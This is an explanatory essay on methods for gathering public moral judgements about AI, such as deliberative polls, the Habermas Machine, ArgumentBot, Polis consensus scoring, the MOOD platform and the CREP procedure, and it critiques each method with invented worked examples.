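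These events also seem to lead participants to start using AI. The share of Turkish participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%, and in the 2023 forum the share who had used a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points in every country. More people also came to think that AI has a positive impact, including in the United States, where the figure rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. People may reasonably come to like a technology more as they learn about it. But these are before-and-after figures, and the company paying for the exercise sells the technology, so it would help to subtract the control group's change here as well.

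By November 2025, other companies had joined. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes an industry-wide forum on AI agents with Meta, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Outside academics and organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefing materials. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, favoured using agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent finalises an action. They also wanted agents to adapt to a user's culture, but according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, they preferred that the agent ask the user about this rather than guess from location or language.

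A conditional answer like this is more useful to a designer than a yes or no because it shows what would have to change. It still leaves a lot undecided. For example, an agent that asks for approval 40 times a day technically meets the condition, but its user will soon approve requests without reading them.

Some recent forums have moved from how a product should behave to who should decide and what the law should require. Meta's forum on AI wearables, also in November 2025, covered who should decide on the use of AI glasses in different environments, according to a report by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026). A month earlier, the lab had asked people about proposals in a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about consumers. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports samples of 202 people from across the country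 and 52 from Colorado. Even a perfectly random sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a Colorado legislator could learn more from the participants' reasons than from their percentages.

Keeping participants until the end is also difficult. In *Deliberating AI in India*, Serban reports that 271 of the 570 people in the treatment and control groups of a national deliberation completed the second survey. If those who disliked the event were more likely to drop out, average opinion could shift without anyone changing their mind.

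### An AI mediator that drafts common ground

In the Stanford forums, software only manages the discussion among participants. It has a larger role in the Habermas Machine, a system that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in a 2024 paper in *Science*. The system, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, uses language models to write a statement that a small group can endorse.

Imagine that Maya and four others use it for the question about the teenager. Each privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it. One language model then drafts many candidate statements for the whole group. A second model predicts how much each member would agree with each draft, based on the paragraph that member wrote, and the system turns these predictions into a ranking for each person. Finally, it combines the rankings as if the members had voted. Here is an invented result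 with three drafts:

- **A:** The chatbot should always alert the parents.
- **B:** It should alert an adult the teenager chooses, and call emergency services if the danger is immediate.
- **C:** It should never break a confidence.

| Members | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|
| Two members | A, then B, then C |
| Two members | C, then B, then A |
| Maya | B, then A, then C |

The system compares the drafts in pairs. B beats A by three votes to two, since Maya and the two supporters of C prefer B. B also beats C by three to two, with the votes of Maya and the two supporters of A. B therefore wins, even though only one person ranks it first. Tessler and colleagues used the Schulze method, which also has a rule for cases where no draft beats all the others.

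The members have not voted on anything yet. If the second model misreads Maya's paragraph and predicts that she would put A first, A beats both alternatives three to two. Such mistakes may be more common for people who write in a dialect or struggle to express themselves, which would give them less influence over the result.

The members can correct some of these errors. In the experiments, they ranked a few of the leading drafts themselves and then wrote criticisms of the winner. Maya, for example, might object that a seven-year-old can't sensibly choose an adult. The system used the criticisms to write new drafts. The members ranked those, then chose between the original winner and the new one. A round on one question took about 15 minutes.

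Participants endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators, and the system took seconds to produce them rather than minutes. Participants preferred the revised statements to the original ones, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The original statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority somewhat more weight. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to its success. Repeating the study with a demographically representative British sample gave similar results.

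Tessler and colleagues tested the system on general policy questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, so its use for judgements about AI needs separate evidence. Most adults understand what voting involves, but many don't know what a chatbot can detect or who can read its logs. The mediator combines opinions and does not supply expert evidence, so if all five members wrongly believe a chatbot can reliably recognise a joke about suicide, their common ground will include that mistake.

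High endorsement can also hide disagreement. Everyone may accept that a chatbot should act "when the danger is immediate" while having different dangers in mind. A developer would discover this when trying to write a rule from the statement. Members who talk to each other might discover it sooner, but the mediator gives Maya a group statement and no chance to question the person who disagrees with her.

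### Supplying arguments that nobody has raised

ArgumentBot joins live online discussions and raises arguments that participants haven't mentioned. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) tested it with groups of four or five people, who spent ten minutes in a chatroom discussing whether healthcare should use AI. The researchers had compiled a list of arguments from the answers of 66 European experts. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the chat with the list and picked a missing argument at random. The bot then posted it as a question beginning "Have you considered".

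The first experiment had 1,786 participants. Groups without the bot mentioned an average of 14.7 different arguments, compared with 16.2 in groups with it. In the second experiment, with 2,611 participants, the bot appeared under four different labels:

| Label of the bot | Average number of arguments per group |
|---|---|
| No bot | 15.4 |
| Participant | 16.2 |
| AI participant | 16.4 |
| AI moderator | 16.6 |
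| Moderator | 17.4 |

The bot seems to broaden discussions, at least when people see it as a moderator. When it posed as an ordinary participant, it significantly increased the number of arguments each person mentioned in the first experiment but had no effect in the second. The gain is also modest given that the bot posted three new arguments itself. Vuk and colleagues count an argument when participants respond to it as well as when they introduce it, so much of the increase could come from people answering the bot. They did not measure whether anyone's judgement improved.

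Other hoped-for benefits did not appear. The bot had no effect on how evenly people contributed. Contrary to what Vuk and colleagues expected, participants in groups with the bot in the second experiment felt they had less opportunity to contribute, and in three of the four bot conditions they rated the discussion as less representative of different viewpoints. Perhaps people felt that the bot was taking up space in a ten-minute conversation, or seeing a list of missing arguments made them notice how much they had left out.

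The bot's questions can also favour one side. In one chat, after participants had raised bias in AI systems, the bot asked whether they had considered that AI can be more reliable than humans in healthcare. Although phrased as a question, this was a disputed factual claim coming from a moderator. Because the bot picks arguments at random, its contributions should reflect the balance of the list over many discussions, but each group sees only three arguments. The experts who suggested the arguments and the researchers who sorted them therefore have some of the same influence as the people who write the briefing for a deliberative poll.

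### Disagreements with no middle ground

The Habermas Machine is designed to find a statement that everybody can accept, which may be the wrong aim for some questions. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is about conflicts over issues such as abortion, where people start from incompatible values and treat their position as part of who they are. There may be no principled compromise, and people often avoid these conversations because of the possible social consequences.

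They also criticise tools that aim to make people more moderate. If someone moves from 7 to 4 on a scale about immigration after talking to a chatbot, the score doesn't show whether she reconsidered, tired of the conversation, or deferred to a machine that seemed to know more.

Their prototype, CONSIDER, instead has a language model present one person with a coherent opposing view. The design follows John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* for engaging with people one disagrees with because they may be right, partly right, or wrong in a way that helps one understand one's own position better. None of these reasons requires the two sides to agree. For Maya, success might mean that she still wants the chatbot to alert parents but can now explain why the counsellor disagrees, and has decided what she would say to a teenager whose father hits her.

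This seems a better goal for radical disagreements, but it is harder to measure than agreement, and CONSIDER is only a prototype. A trial could ask users to write out the opposing case before and after using it, and have people who hold that view judge whether each account is fair. CONSIDER also works with one person at a time, so it might prepare people for a collective discussion but can't replace one. An opponent who never gets hurt or angry makes disagreement less risky, but learning to deal with those reactions may be part of what people need from a discussion.

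### Who would join, and who might be swayed

In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) argue that people who agree to take part in experiments with AI mediators have to use the system or have an incentive to, whereas citizens can stay away from a real consultation. In February 2025 they surveyed 1,850 Germans, with quotas to match the population. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. The researchers randomly attributed three tasks to an AI system and three to humans.

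After each description, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked respondents how interested they would be in joining such a session and, among other things, whether they trusted the process, thought it fair, and expected it to include diverse views. People were less willing to join when AI did the task, and expected the discussion to be worse. This penalty was smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI or tended to attribute human qualities to it, and larger among those who saw more risks.

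The descriptions differed only in who did the task, so this is good evidence about first impressions. It is weaker evidence about what people would do, because respondents imagined a session without having to sign up for one. Someone who dislikes the idea of an AI moderator might also hardly notice it in practice. In Vuk and colleagues' chatrooms, labelling the bot as AI made no significant difference to the number of arguments people raised. The two findings are compatible, because a label can deter people from joining and still have little effect on those who join.

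This reluctance could bias discussions about AI in particular. Suppose that half the public is worried about AI, and that 80% of the worried and 20% of the others oppose AI decisions on welfare claims. Overall opposition is then 50%. If an AI moderator makes worried people half as likely to attend, they will be a third of the participants, and opposition among participants will start at 40%. Weighting by age or education won't fix this, because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that the divide did not follow the usual social divisions. An organiser could weight by the attitudes to AI recorded in the first survey, or offer groups with human moderators to anyone who prefers them.

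People who do join face a different risk, which is that the AI may change their views. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026 that AI systems are more persuasive than expert humans. A mediator's job is to help a group express its own views, not to persuade it. But the Habermas Machine selects statements by predicting what each member will endorse, and members may endorse a statement because it captures what they think or because it is written well enough to change what they think. Groups were less divided afterwards, which fits either explanation. The Kent experiments on AI advice also give reason to doubt that telling people about the AI would be enough to protect them.

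Human moderators can also steer a group, and an organiser can't rerun the same discussion with a different moderator. AI mediators are easier to test. The organiser could give the same written opinions to mediators from several developers and compare the statements they produce, or randomly assign groups to different mediators and compare the members' private answers afterwards. If groups with one company's mediator were consistently more favourable to AI companies, the organiser would have good reason to suspect the mediator. This check seems especially important when the company that built the mediator will have to follow the rules the group recommends.

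## Counting votes and scoring moral acceptability

When the Habermas Machine combined the rankings in Maya's group, draft B won because it beat each of the other drafts in a one-to-one comparison. Only Maya ranked it first. If the system had counted only first choices from the same rankings, A and C would have tied with two votes each and B would have come last. Any method that turns many answers into one result needs a rule for combining them. Choosing that rule is partly a moral decision, in this case about whether a draft that everyone ranks first or second is better than one that two people rank first and two people rank last.

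### How Polis sorts people into groups

Polis is the best-known wiki survey, a survey in which participants vote on statements and add their own for others to vote on. Governments and political movements have used it, and Anthropic has used it to collect principles for a language model. Its developers explain the method in *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021).

A participant sees one short statement at a time and chooses agree, disagree or pass. She can stop whenever she likes and can submit statements of her own, but she can't reply to anyone else's. The software records agree as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0, in a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Here is an invented example about chatbots and teenagers in danger:

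| | "Alert the parents" | "Let the teenager choose an adult" | "Never break a confidence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Jonas | +1 | +1 | not seen |
| Kim | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Leo | −1 | not seen | +1 |

The software fills each gap with the average of the other votes in that column. Jonas therefore gets +0.33 for "Never break a confidence", even though he wants the chatbot to alert parents. These guesses matter because gaps are common. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis consultations and found that when the list of statements was open-ended, the median participant voted on about 15% of them. Most of that participant's row would therefore be averages of other people's votes.

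A real matrix can have hundreds of columns. To reduce it to a two-dimensional map, the software uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which participants differ most and then the direction that captures most of the remaining differences. In the example, the first direction would run roughly from people who would alert the parents to people who would keep the secret. People with few votes land near the centre because the software fills in their missing votes with averages, so it then moves them outwards. It doubles the distance from the centre for someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements. It generally leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes.

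A method called k-means then divides the participants on the map into groups. It starts with *k* centre points, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its participants, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The software tries every *k* from two to five and picks the one that gives the most compact and distinct groups. It never tries one, so it splits participants into at least two groups even when they agree on almost everything.

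In 2015, a Taiwanese consultation platform called vTaiwan used Polis to ask whether Uber should be allowed to operate. Nearly 2,000 people took part. Moderators removed unclear, irrelevant and repetitive statements, and the software removed people who had cast too few votes, which left 1,238 participants and 98 statements. The participants formed two groups, one for Uber and one against. The map of participants captured only about 28% of the variation in their votes, so two people who were close together on it could still disagree about a lot.

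### Group-aware consensus

Once it has the groups, Polis estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with each statement:

P(agree | *g*) = (number in group *g* who agree + 1) / (number in group *g* who voted + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody in the group has voted, and keep a handful of votes from producing a probability of 0 or 1. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the estimate as much as a disagreement does. The group-aware consensus score is the product of these estimates over all the groups:

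score = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2) × …

Suppose group A contains 90% of the participants and group B the other 10%, and both groups are large enough that the extra 1 and 2 make no difference.

| | Agreement in A | Agreement in B | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 90% | 80% | 89% | 0.72 |
| Statement Y | 99% | 20% | 91% | 0.198 |

Y wins an ordinary vote, but X has a much higher score. The score gives both groups equal weight whatever their size, so one member of B changes B's percentage nine times as much as one member of A changes A's. *Group Informed Consensus*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, explains that the score is meant to counter a "tyranny of the majority", and that one small group united against a statement can keep it from scoring highly.

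The score protects any minority in this way, whether or not it has a good reason to object. Suppose that B consists of landlords who use software to turn away tenants with foreign names. If Y would ban the practice, it still scores 0.198. A statement that protected B at A's expense would also score 0.198 if 99% of B and only 20% of A agreed with it. High-scoring statements therefore don't require any group to give up much. They are a good starting point for negotiation, but a poor guide to correcting an injustice that benefits one of the groups.

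In the Uber consultation, both groups thought drivers should have liability insurance, a requirement specific enough to put into a law. Both also wanted fair regulation, but they disagreed about whether Uber was already sufficiently regulated, so a high score for "fair regulation" would have given the government very little guidance.

### Adding or redrawing groups

Multiplying probabilities makes the score fall as the number of groups grows. A statement with 90% agreement in every group scores 0.9² = 0.81 with two groups and 0.9⁵ = 0.59 with five. This makes a fixed pass mark or a comparison between two consultations misleading, but it doesn't affect comparisons between statements in the same consultation if every group has voted on them in large numbers. Taking the *k*th root of the score, where *k* is the number of groups, would solve the problem by giving 0.9 in both examples.

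A statement with few votes can also score low even when everyone who voted on it agreed. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a vTaiwan consultation on AI regulation in which 104 people voted online and Polis reported five opinion groups, an average of about 21 people each. If five people in each group had voted on a statement submitted late and all 25 had agreed, each group's estimate would be 6/7 and the score would be 0.46. The statement would rank below one with many votes and 90% agreement in every group.

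The number of groups is also somewhat arbitrary. Polis updates its map while people are voting and starts each calculation from the previous result. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number changed in 42 of 112 consultations and rose in 33 of those. He does not claim his groups are more accurate. But going from two groups to four would cut the score of a statement with 90% agreement in every group from 0.81 to 0.66. He also could not reproduce the reported groups from the published data, because the files don't include the earlier states of the map.

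A deeper problem is that Polis groups people by how they vote rather than by what they stand to lose. Suppose 100 people, including 20 welfare claimants, vote on whether AI should decide welfare applications. Ninety percent of non-claimants agree, but only 30% of claimants do. Most of the other statements are about AI in general, so the software sorts the voters into 50 enthusiasts and 50 sceptics, with ten claimants in each group. Agreement is then 78% in both groups, for a score of 0.78 × 0.78 = 0.61. If the groups had been claimants and non-claimants, the score would have been 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The score protects minorities that vote alike on many statements, but these claimants voted alike on only one.

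Conveners, as Polis calls the organisers, can partly correct this by adding statements that record facts about participants, such as "I currently claim a benefit", and then calculating agreement separately for claimants. But they need to think of this beforehand. They also have to decide which groups should have separate results, and they can't determine that from the voting data.

### Which statements people get to vote on

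Conveners and developers influence the outcome before anyone counts a vote. In Gelauff's data, the median convener wrote 23 statements before opening the consultation, and about half of conveners let others see a new statement only after approving it. Overall, they rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted, though the typical convener rejected a much smaller share.

The software also chooses which statement each participant sees next. Its formula favours statements that are new, that help separate the groups, or that people tend to agree with. After ten votes, a statement that everyone has agreed with is 121 times as likely to be shown next as an otherwise similar one that everyone has rejected. After 30 votes, it is 961 times as likely. This spares participants from voting on proposals that are unlikely to win support, but it can work against the aim of protecting minorities.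 If the first ten people to see a statement belong to the majority and reject it, the minority that needs it may rarely see it.

Of the statements with at least ten votes from people other than their authors, 82% had more agreement than disagreement. The formula may contribute to this, or people may tend to write statements that others agree with. From March 2025 to July 2026, a software bug gave all statements the same chance of appearing. Gelauff suggests comparing consultations from that period with earlier ones, which could help to distinguish between the two explanations.

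All Our Ideas, another wiki survey, has participants choose which of two statements they prefer. According to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), the tool uses these choices to estimate how likely a random participant is to choose a given statement over another random one. This ranks priorities, which Polis does badly, since 95% of people may agree with both a trivial proposal and an urgent one. But some statement will rank first even if most people dislike everything on the list, so the ranking doesn't show how much support each statement has, as agreement votes do.

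It is also unclear whether participants feel represented by the results. *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* describes a randomised trial that compared Polis's summaries with those of two newer algorithms. Gelauff reports that participants felt better represented by the summary based on social choice theory than by Polis's. Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision.

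The Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis, advises against using Polis scores to approve a decision. It recommends Polis for collecting and understanding opinions early in a process, and says it can't give a "stamp of approval" at the end, when a referendum would be more suitable.

### Massive Open Online Deliberation

A high score on Polis shows that a statement has broad support, which is a form of social acceptance. Researchers at Delft University of Technology wanted to measure moral acceptability as well, and built a platform called Massive Open Online Deliberation (MOOD) to do so. Verdiesen, Dignum and Van Den Hoven (2018), in *Measuring moral acceptability in E-deliberation*, describe four stages:

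1. A user proposes an open question, such as what a town council should do to improve the air in the city centre, and has four weeks to find enough supporters.
2. Participants suggest alternatives, such as electric cars or a low-emission zone, and add arguments for and against them. Each argument must include a factual claim with a link to its source. The five alternatives with the most votes go through.
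3. Participants rank these five, and the Schulze method combines the rankings to measure social acceptance. They then assess the moral acceptability of each alternative, either by filling in a questionnaire or by discussing values.
4. The platform publishes both sets of results.

Asking for sources separates disputes about facts from disputes about values, but Verdiesen and colleagues concede that a link doesn't make a claim true. Users can report a doubtful claim to an administrator. The team planned to have panels of users and experts handle these reports instead but had not built that feature.

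*MOOD*, an earlier paper on the prototype by Verdiesen, Cligge and colleagues, explains that users can't see the vote counts in the second stage, to discourage them from voting for an alternative because it is popular. This is a sensible precaution, but someone could still vote several times by registering with several email addresses. The second stage also limits what the later stages can do for minorities. If a majority supports the same five alternatives, an alternative that only a minority supports drops out before anyone assesses whether it is morally better.

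### A Schulze vote with nine people

The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses, begins by comparing the alternatives in pairs. Sometimes none of them beats all the others. Suppose nine voters rank three alternatives:

- four rank them A, B, C;
- three rank them B, C, A;
- two rank them C, A, B.

A beats B by six votes to three, B beats C by seven to two, and C beats A by five to four. Every alternative loses to one of the others, even though each voter has a consistent ranking.

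To choose a winner, the Schulze method also considers indirect wins. B loses to A directly, but B beats C and C beats A, which gives B a path to A. A path is only as strong as its weakest win, so this one has a strength of five, from C's five votes against A. The method finds the strongest path in each direction for every pair:

| Pair | Strongest path one way | Strongest path the other way |
|---|---|---|
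| A and B | A to B: 6 | B to C to A: 5 |
| A and C | A to B to C: 6 | C to A: 5 |
| B and C | B to C: 7 | C to A to B: 5 |

A wins because it has the stronger path against each rival, followed by B and then C. The same ranking would result from ignoring the narrowest of the three majorities, the five people who prefer C to A.

Other reasonable rules give different results. If everybody voted for their two favorite alternatives, B would win with seven votes to A's six and C's five. If a first place were worth two points and a second place one, A and B would tie at ten points. The fewest voters rank B last, and the most rank A first. The nine rankings don't determine which of these matters more.

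Verdiesen and colleagues chose the Schulze method partly because they believed it protects minority viewpoints. The method uses every voter's full ranking, but an alternative that beats each of its rivals by a majority always wins. If 51 people rank three alternatives A, B, C and 49 rank them C, B, A, then A wins and the minority is no better protected than in an ordinary majority vote, even though B would have spared those 49 people their last choice.

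### The discussion of values in Rotterdam

In July 2017, the city of Rotterdam used the MOOD process at a citizens' event that combined face-to-face discussion with online tools. The organisers invited 1,500 residents, and 616 took an active part. They worked in groups on education, identity, radicalisation, social media and cooperation. For each issue, they proposed four alternatives, including doing nothing, and ranked them. They then discussed which values were at stake and what each value meant to them, and ranked the alternatives again.

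Half of the participants changed their rankings after discussion, and the group's first choice changed on 15 of the 65 issues. One group considered how to make educators aware of the skills that children need to take part in society. Its first choice changed from more dialogue between schools and parents to drama lessons on social themes with parents taking part.

No comparison group ranked the alternatives twice without the discussion, so some of these changes may have happened anyway. Swapping third and fourth choices also counts as a change, even though people may not have firm views about which of two unattractive alternatives is worse. The exit questionnaire suggests a benefit that rankings don't capture, since 60.5% of participants who had kept their rankings and 77% of those who had changed them said they understood other people's positions better. Only 303 people filled in the questionnaire,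 though, and they may have been the more enthusiastic ones.

*Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment* (Verdiesen and Dignum, 2023) later used the same kind of discussion to study autonomous weapons. Discussion seems the more promising of MOOD's two approaches to moral acceptability, because participants can raise any value they like and explain what they mean by it. But it doesn't produce a score, and it takes too much time with very large groups. Verdiesen and colleagues proposed the questionnaire for those groups, but Rotterdam did not use it.

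### What the moral questionnaire measures

The questionnaire is an adaptation of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to study what people care about when they make moral judgements. The original asks how relevant various considerations are when someone decides whether something is right or wrong, such as "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally." The students who tested it found that the questions made little sense when applied to policy alternatives, so the MOOD team reworded them. Participants now say whether they think each of seven things would happen as a result of an alternative:

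| Principle | Would someone … |
|---|---|
| Harm | suffer emotionally? |
| Harm | care for someone weak or vulnerable? |
| Fairness | be treated differently from others? |
| Fairness | act unfairly? |
| Fairness | be denied his or her rights? |
| Authority | show a lack of respect for authority? |
| Authority | take action that will cause chaos or disorder? |

They answer on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), and the platform reports a simple average.

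The original questions measure a person's values, while the reworded ones mostly measure her predictions about a policy's effects. A psychologist might predict emotional suffering better than a thousand voters can, and neither prediction settles whether the suffering is justified. The word "someone" also sets a very low bar, because almost any traffic policy will upset somebody. The answer doesn't distinguish a policy that mildly annoys one driver from one that ruins a hundred shops. Verdiesen and colleagues acknowledge that the new wording affects the questionnaire's validity and that they did not test it.

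The two harm questions also point in opposite directions. Suffering counts against an alternative, whereas caring for the vulnerable counts in its favour. Researchers normally handle this by reversing the scale for one of the questions before averaging, so that 1 becomes 5 and 5 becomes 1. Verdiesen and colleagues mention only a simple average and no reversal. Two invented plans show what happens without one:

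| | Someone suffers | Someone cares for the vulnerable | Simple average | Average with the second question reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind plan | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Cruel plan | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Without the reversal, the best and worst possible plans get the same score for harm. The software may have reversed the question even though this isn't described in the paper, so anyone using the scores would need to check.

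The fairness questions have a similar problem. A low-emission zone that exempts disabled drivers scores lower because it treats them differently from others, although many people would consider the exemption fair. The authority questions would lower the score of a peaceful strike for better working conditions.

The team used only three of the theory's foundations and left out loyalty, purity and liberty. They planned to add these later, but Verdiesen and colleagues note that even the full theory omits some values, including ecology, sustainability and privacy. Their example is a debate about air pollution, so participants who think the city owes something to nature have no question that lets them express that view.

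### Whether averaging escapes popularity

Even if the team used validated questions that covered every value and scales that pointed the same way, the score would still be an average of what participants think. For example, a town might survey 100 people about using facial recognition to keep homeless people out of its shopping centre. If ninety residents strongly disagree that anyone would be denied their rights (5 points) and ten homeless people strongly agree (1 point), the average is (90 × 5 + 10 × 1) / 100 = 4.6 out of 5, which looks nearly perfect on rights. The ten people who would be excluded have no more influence on the moral score than they had on the vote.

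The questionnaire can separate moral judgements from personal preferences. A driver might rank electric cars first because she wants a subsidy for one, and still say that the subsidy would be unfair to people who can't afford a car. If most participants answered like this, the council would learn that people have moral doubts about its most popular policy. But the average reflects only how many participants think a proposal deserves acceptance, and how strongly. To find out whether they are right, someone has to examine their judgements, for example by testing them against ethical theories.

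Verdiesen and colleagues say that a high or low score doesn't mean that policymakers should choose or reject an alternative. They also wanted participants to see the moral results and then vote again, and hoped eventually to develop an online model of reflective equilibrium. The prototype showed each participant her own moral scores but had no second vote. With a second vote, the driver could notice that her first choice was a policy she considered unfair, and change either her ranking or her mind about its fairness. The 90 residents would have no such conflict, since they want the cameras and see nothing wrong with them.

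## Checking public judgements against ethical principles

In the shopping-centre example, ninety residents want cameras that keep homeless people out and see nothing wrong with using such cameras. Counting their answers more carefully won't show whether the residents are right. Savulescu and colleagues proposed a procedure for this kind of problem in 2021, called Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP). Policymakers and ethicists collect the public's judgements, set aside those that look unreliable, and check which of the remaining judgements the main moral theories support.

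### Obeying the public or ignoring it

Savulescu and colleagues developed CREP as an alternative to two simpler policies, one of which is to program cars with whatever the public prefers. Awad and colleagues made a more limited suggestion, that the three strongest preferences found in the Moral Machine experiment (for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old) could be building blocks for machine ethics.

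Savulescu and colleagues object that the strength of a preference is a poor guide. It varies by region. Visitors from the Eastern cluster cared more about sparing the law-abiding than the young, and in the Southern cluster the preference for people of high status was nearly as strong as the one for the young. It also depends on what researchers ask. The Moral Machine had no question about ethnicity or nationality, but smaller studies have found that many people would save compatriots before foreigners, and that some discriminate by race or social class. Even if a global survey found that such a preference was very strong, nobody should program a car to follow it.

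The other policy is to ignore the public, which is John Harris's view. *The Immoral Machine* (Harris 2019) attributes a four-step argument to the Moral Machine's creators. First, they find out what the public prefers. Second, they use this to claim popular acceptance and to persuade buyers and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions. Third, they presume that public agreement gives moral licence to these choices. Fourth, they conclude that a car may kill people outside it to protect those inside. Harris thinks every step fails. Given Awad and colleagues' own warning to policymakers, he is partly criticising a position they don't hold. But the third step would be a mistake, because it treats social acceptance as moral acceptability.

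Savulescu and colleagues agree with Harris that solving a moral dilemma requires reasons, but they don't think moral theory alone can solve it. Theories conflict, so a policymaker could simply pick the one that matches her existing opinion. Theories also rest partly on intuitions about cases. If the public's intuitions don't count, they will all come from a few philosophers with unusual lives, which would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". Savulescu and colleagues also argue that, in a democracy, public support for a policy is some reason to adopt it, though other reasons can outweigh it.

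They also reject letting each owner program her own car, because owners would protect themselves and their families. The result could be worse for everyone, including the owners.

### From survey answers to a policy

CREP has five main steps:

1. **Collect judgements.** Researchers use surveys, focus groups and citizens' juries to gather the public's views, and take experts' views from academic research and statements by professional bodies.
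2. **Screen them.** Researchers remove answers that seem to result from bias, misunderstanding or a poor sample.
3. **Test them.** Deliberators compare the remaining judgements with several ethical theories, with more specific principles, and with existing guidelines and declarations.
4. **Deliberate.** Members of the public discuss the issue in juries or assemblies where this is feasible. Policymakers then work out a recommendation, with help from people such as ethicists, lawyers, scientists and those the decision affects most.
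5. **Hand over the policy.** The recommendation goes to the ordinary democratic process, which can still reject it.

In the third step, a judgement gains support from every theory that agrees with it. More people can accept a policy that makes sense from several moral outlooks, which is Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus. Savulescu and colleagues add, more controversially, that not knowing which theory is right further justifies the policy that fits most of them best.

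If a judgement conflicts with all or most reasonable theories, the deliberators drop it, however popular it is. They also drop policies that neither the public nor most theories support. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no "ready recipe" for cases where some theories support a widespread judgement and others conflict with it.

The procedure differs from Rawls's method in several ways:

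| | Reflective equilibrium as usually practised | CREP |
|---|---|---|
| Who deliberates | Competent judges, in practice mostly professional ethicists | Policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and members of the public |
| Whose judgements they use | The judge's own | The public's |
| Which theories they use | Mainly those the judge already accepts, plus background theories if the equilibrium is wide | Several competing theories, along with principles and guidelines |
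| What they produce | Justified judgements about cases, and revised principles | A justified policy for the democratic process |
| How often they repeat it | Repeatedly | To a limited extent |

A policymaker who follows CREP has to reason with intuitions she may not share. If she thinks age should never matter but most people disagree, her task as their representative is to examine their judgement on its merits.

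### Screening the answers

Few survey respondents meet Rawls's standards for a competent judge, so Savulescu and colleagues screen the answers instead, a process they call "laundering". Researchers should check that people give the same answers when the wording or order of the questions changes. They should also make sure respondents understand the case and have time to think, and that the sample reflects the whole population.

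They should also compare people's statements with their actions, and give the actions more weight. Savulescu and colleagues cite a survey of pregnant women in which fewer than 45% said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, whereas over 90% of women who receive that diagnosis do so. But women who receive a diagnosis may not be typical of those who answer a survey, because a woman who would never end a pregnancy has less reason to take a diagnostic test.

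A bigger difficulty is that behaviour often shows what people want for themselves rather than what they think is right, as in the car-buying research. Savulescu and colleagues don't let those purchase ratings override the moral judgement, and they say governments could offer incentives for the more ethical car or even use coercion. But their rule about behaviour then needs an exception for self-interest, and self-interest probably explains many of the gaps between what people say and do.

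Behaviour is more informative when the person has nothing to gain. In experiments with virtual reality or realistic decisions about sacrificing animals, people were more willing to sacrifice some to save a greater number than their answers to hypothetical dilemmas suggest. Savulescu and colleagues propose using small studies like these to correct the results of large surveys.

Screening could also be circular. If researchers discard the residents' judgement about the cameras because it is prejudiced, they have settled the ethical question before applying any theory. Savulescu and colleagues reply that many checks need no contested ethical claims. Someone who answers the same question differently when the wording changes is inconsistent on any theory. Researchers can also dismiss an intuition that depends only on a person's skin colour without consulting a theory, because no one seriously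 disputes that it is prejudice.

Screening works for easy cases, but Savulescu and colleagues' own example includes a harder one. Respondents in a separate study preferred to save non-disabled people over people with disabilities, even mild ones. Savulescu and colleagues say that those who regard disability as a mere difference might want to screen this preference out at the start. Others would let it through, and some ethical theories might then support it. The outcome could depend on which researcher does the screening.

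### Whether the Moral Machine data pass

Savulescu and colleagues conclude that the Moral Machine probably recorded robust global preferences, despite its self-selected sample. Just over 490,000 visitors filled in an optional form about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these traits reversed any of the nine preferences. Women's preference for sparing women, for example, was only 0.06% stronger than men's.

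This is good evidence that the surplus of young men did not distort the results, but it can't reveal a bias that all the volunteers share. A large sample can't reveal one either. With 490,000 respondents, the margin of sampling error on a percentage is only about 0.14 points, but that figure doesn't account for any difference between volunteers and everyone else. Only about a fifth of visitors filled in the form, so the respondents had selected themselves twice. A random sample of 1,000 people answering the same dilemmas would be a better check than another million volunteers.

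The evidence on framing is also limited, because screening can detect only the framing effects that someone has thought to test. Visitors who saw only the pictures answered like those who read the descriptions, which Savulescu and colleagues take as a sign that the answers are "close enough to their considered judgments". But both groups faced the same forced choice, and Bigman and Gray got very different answers when they added the option of equal treatment.

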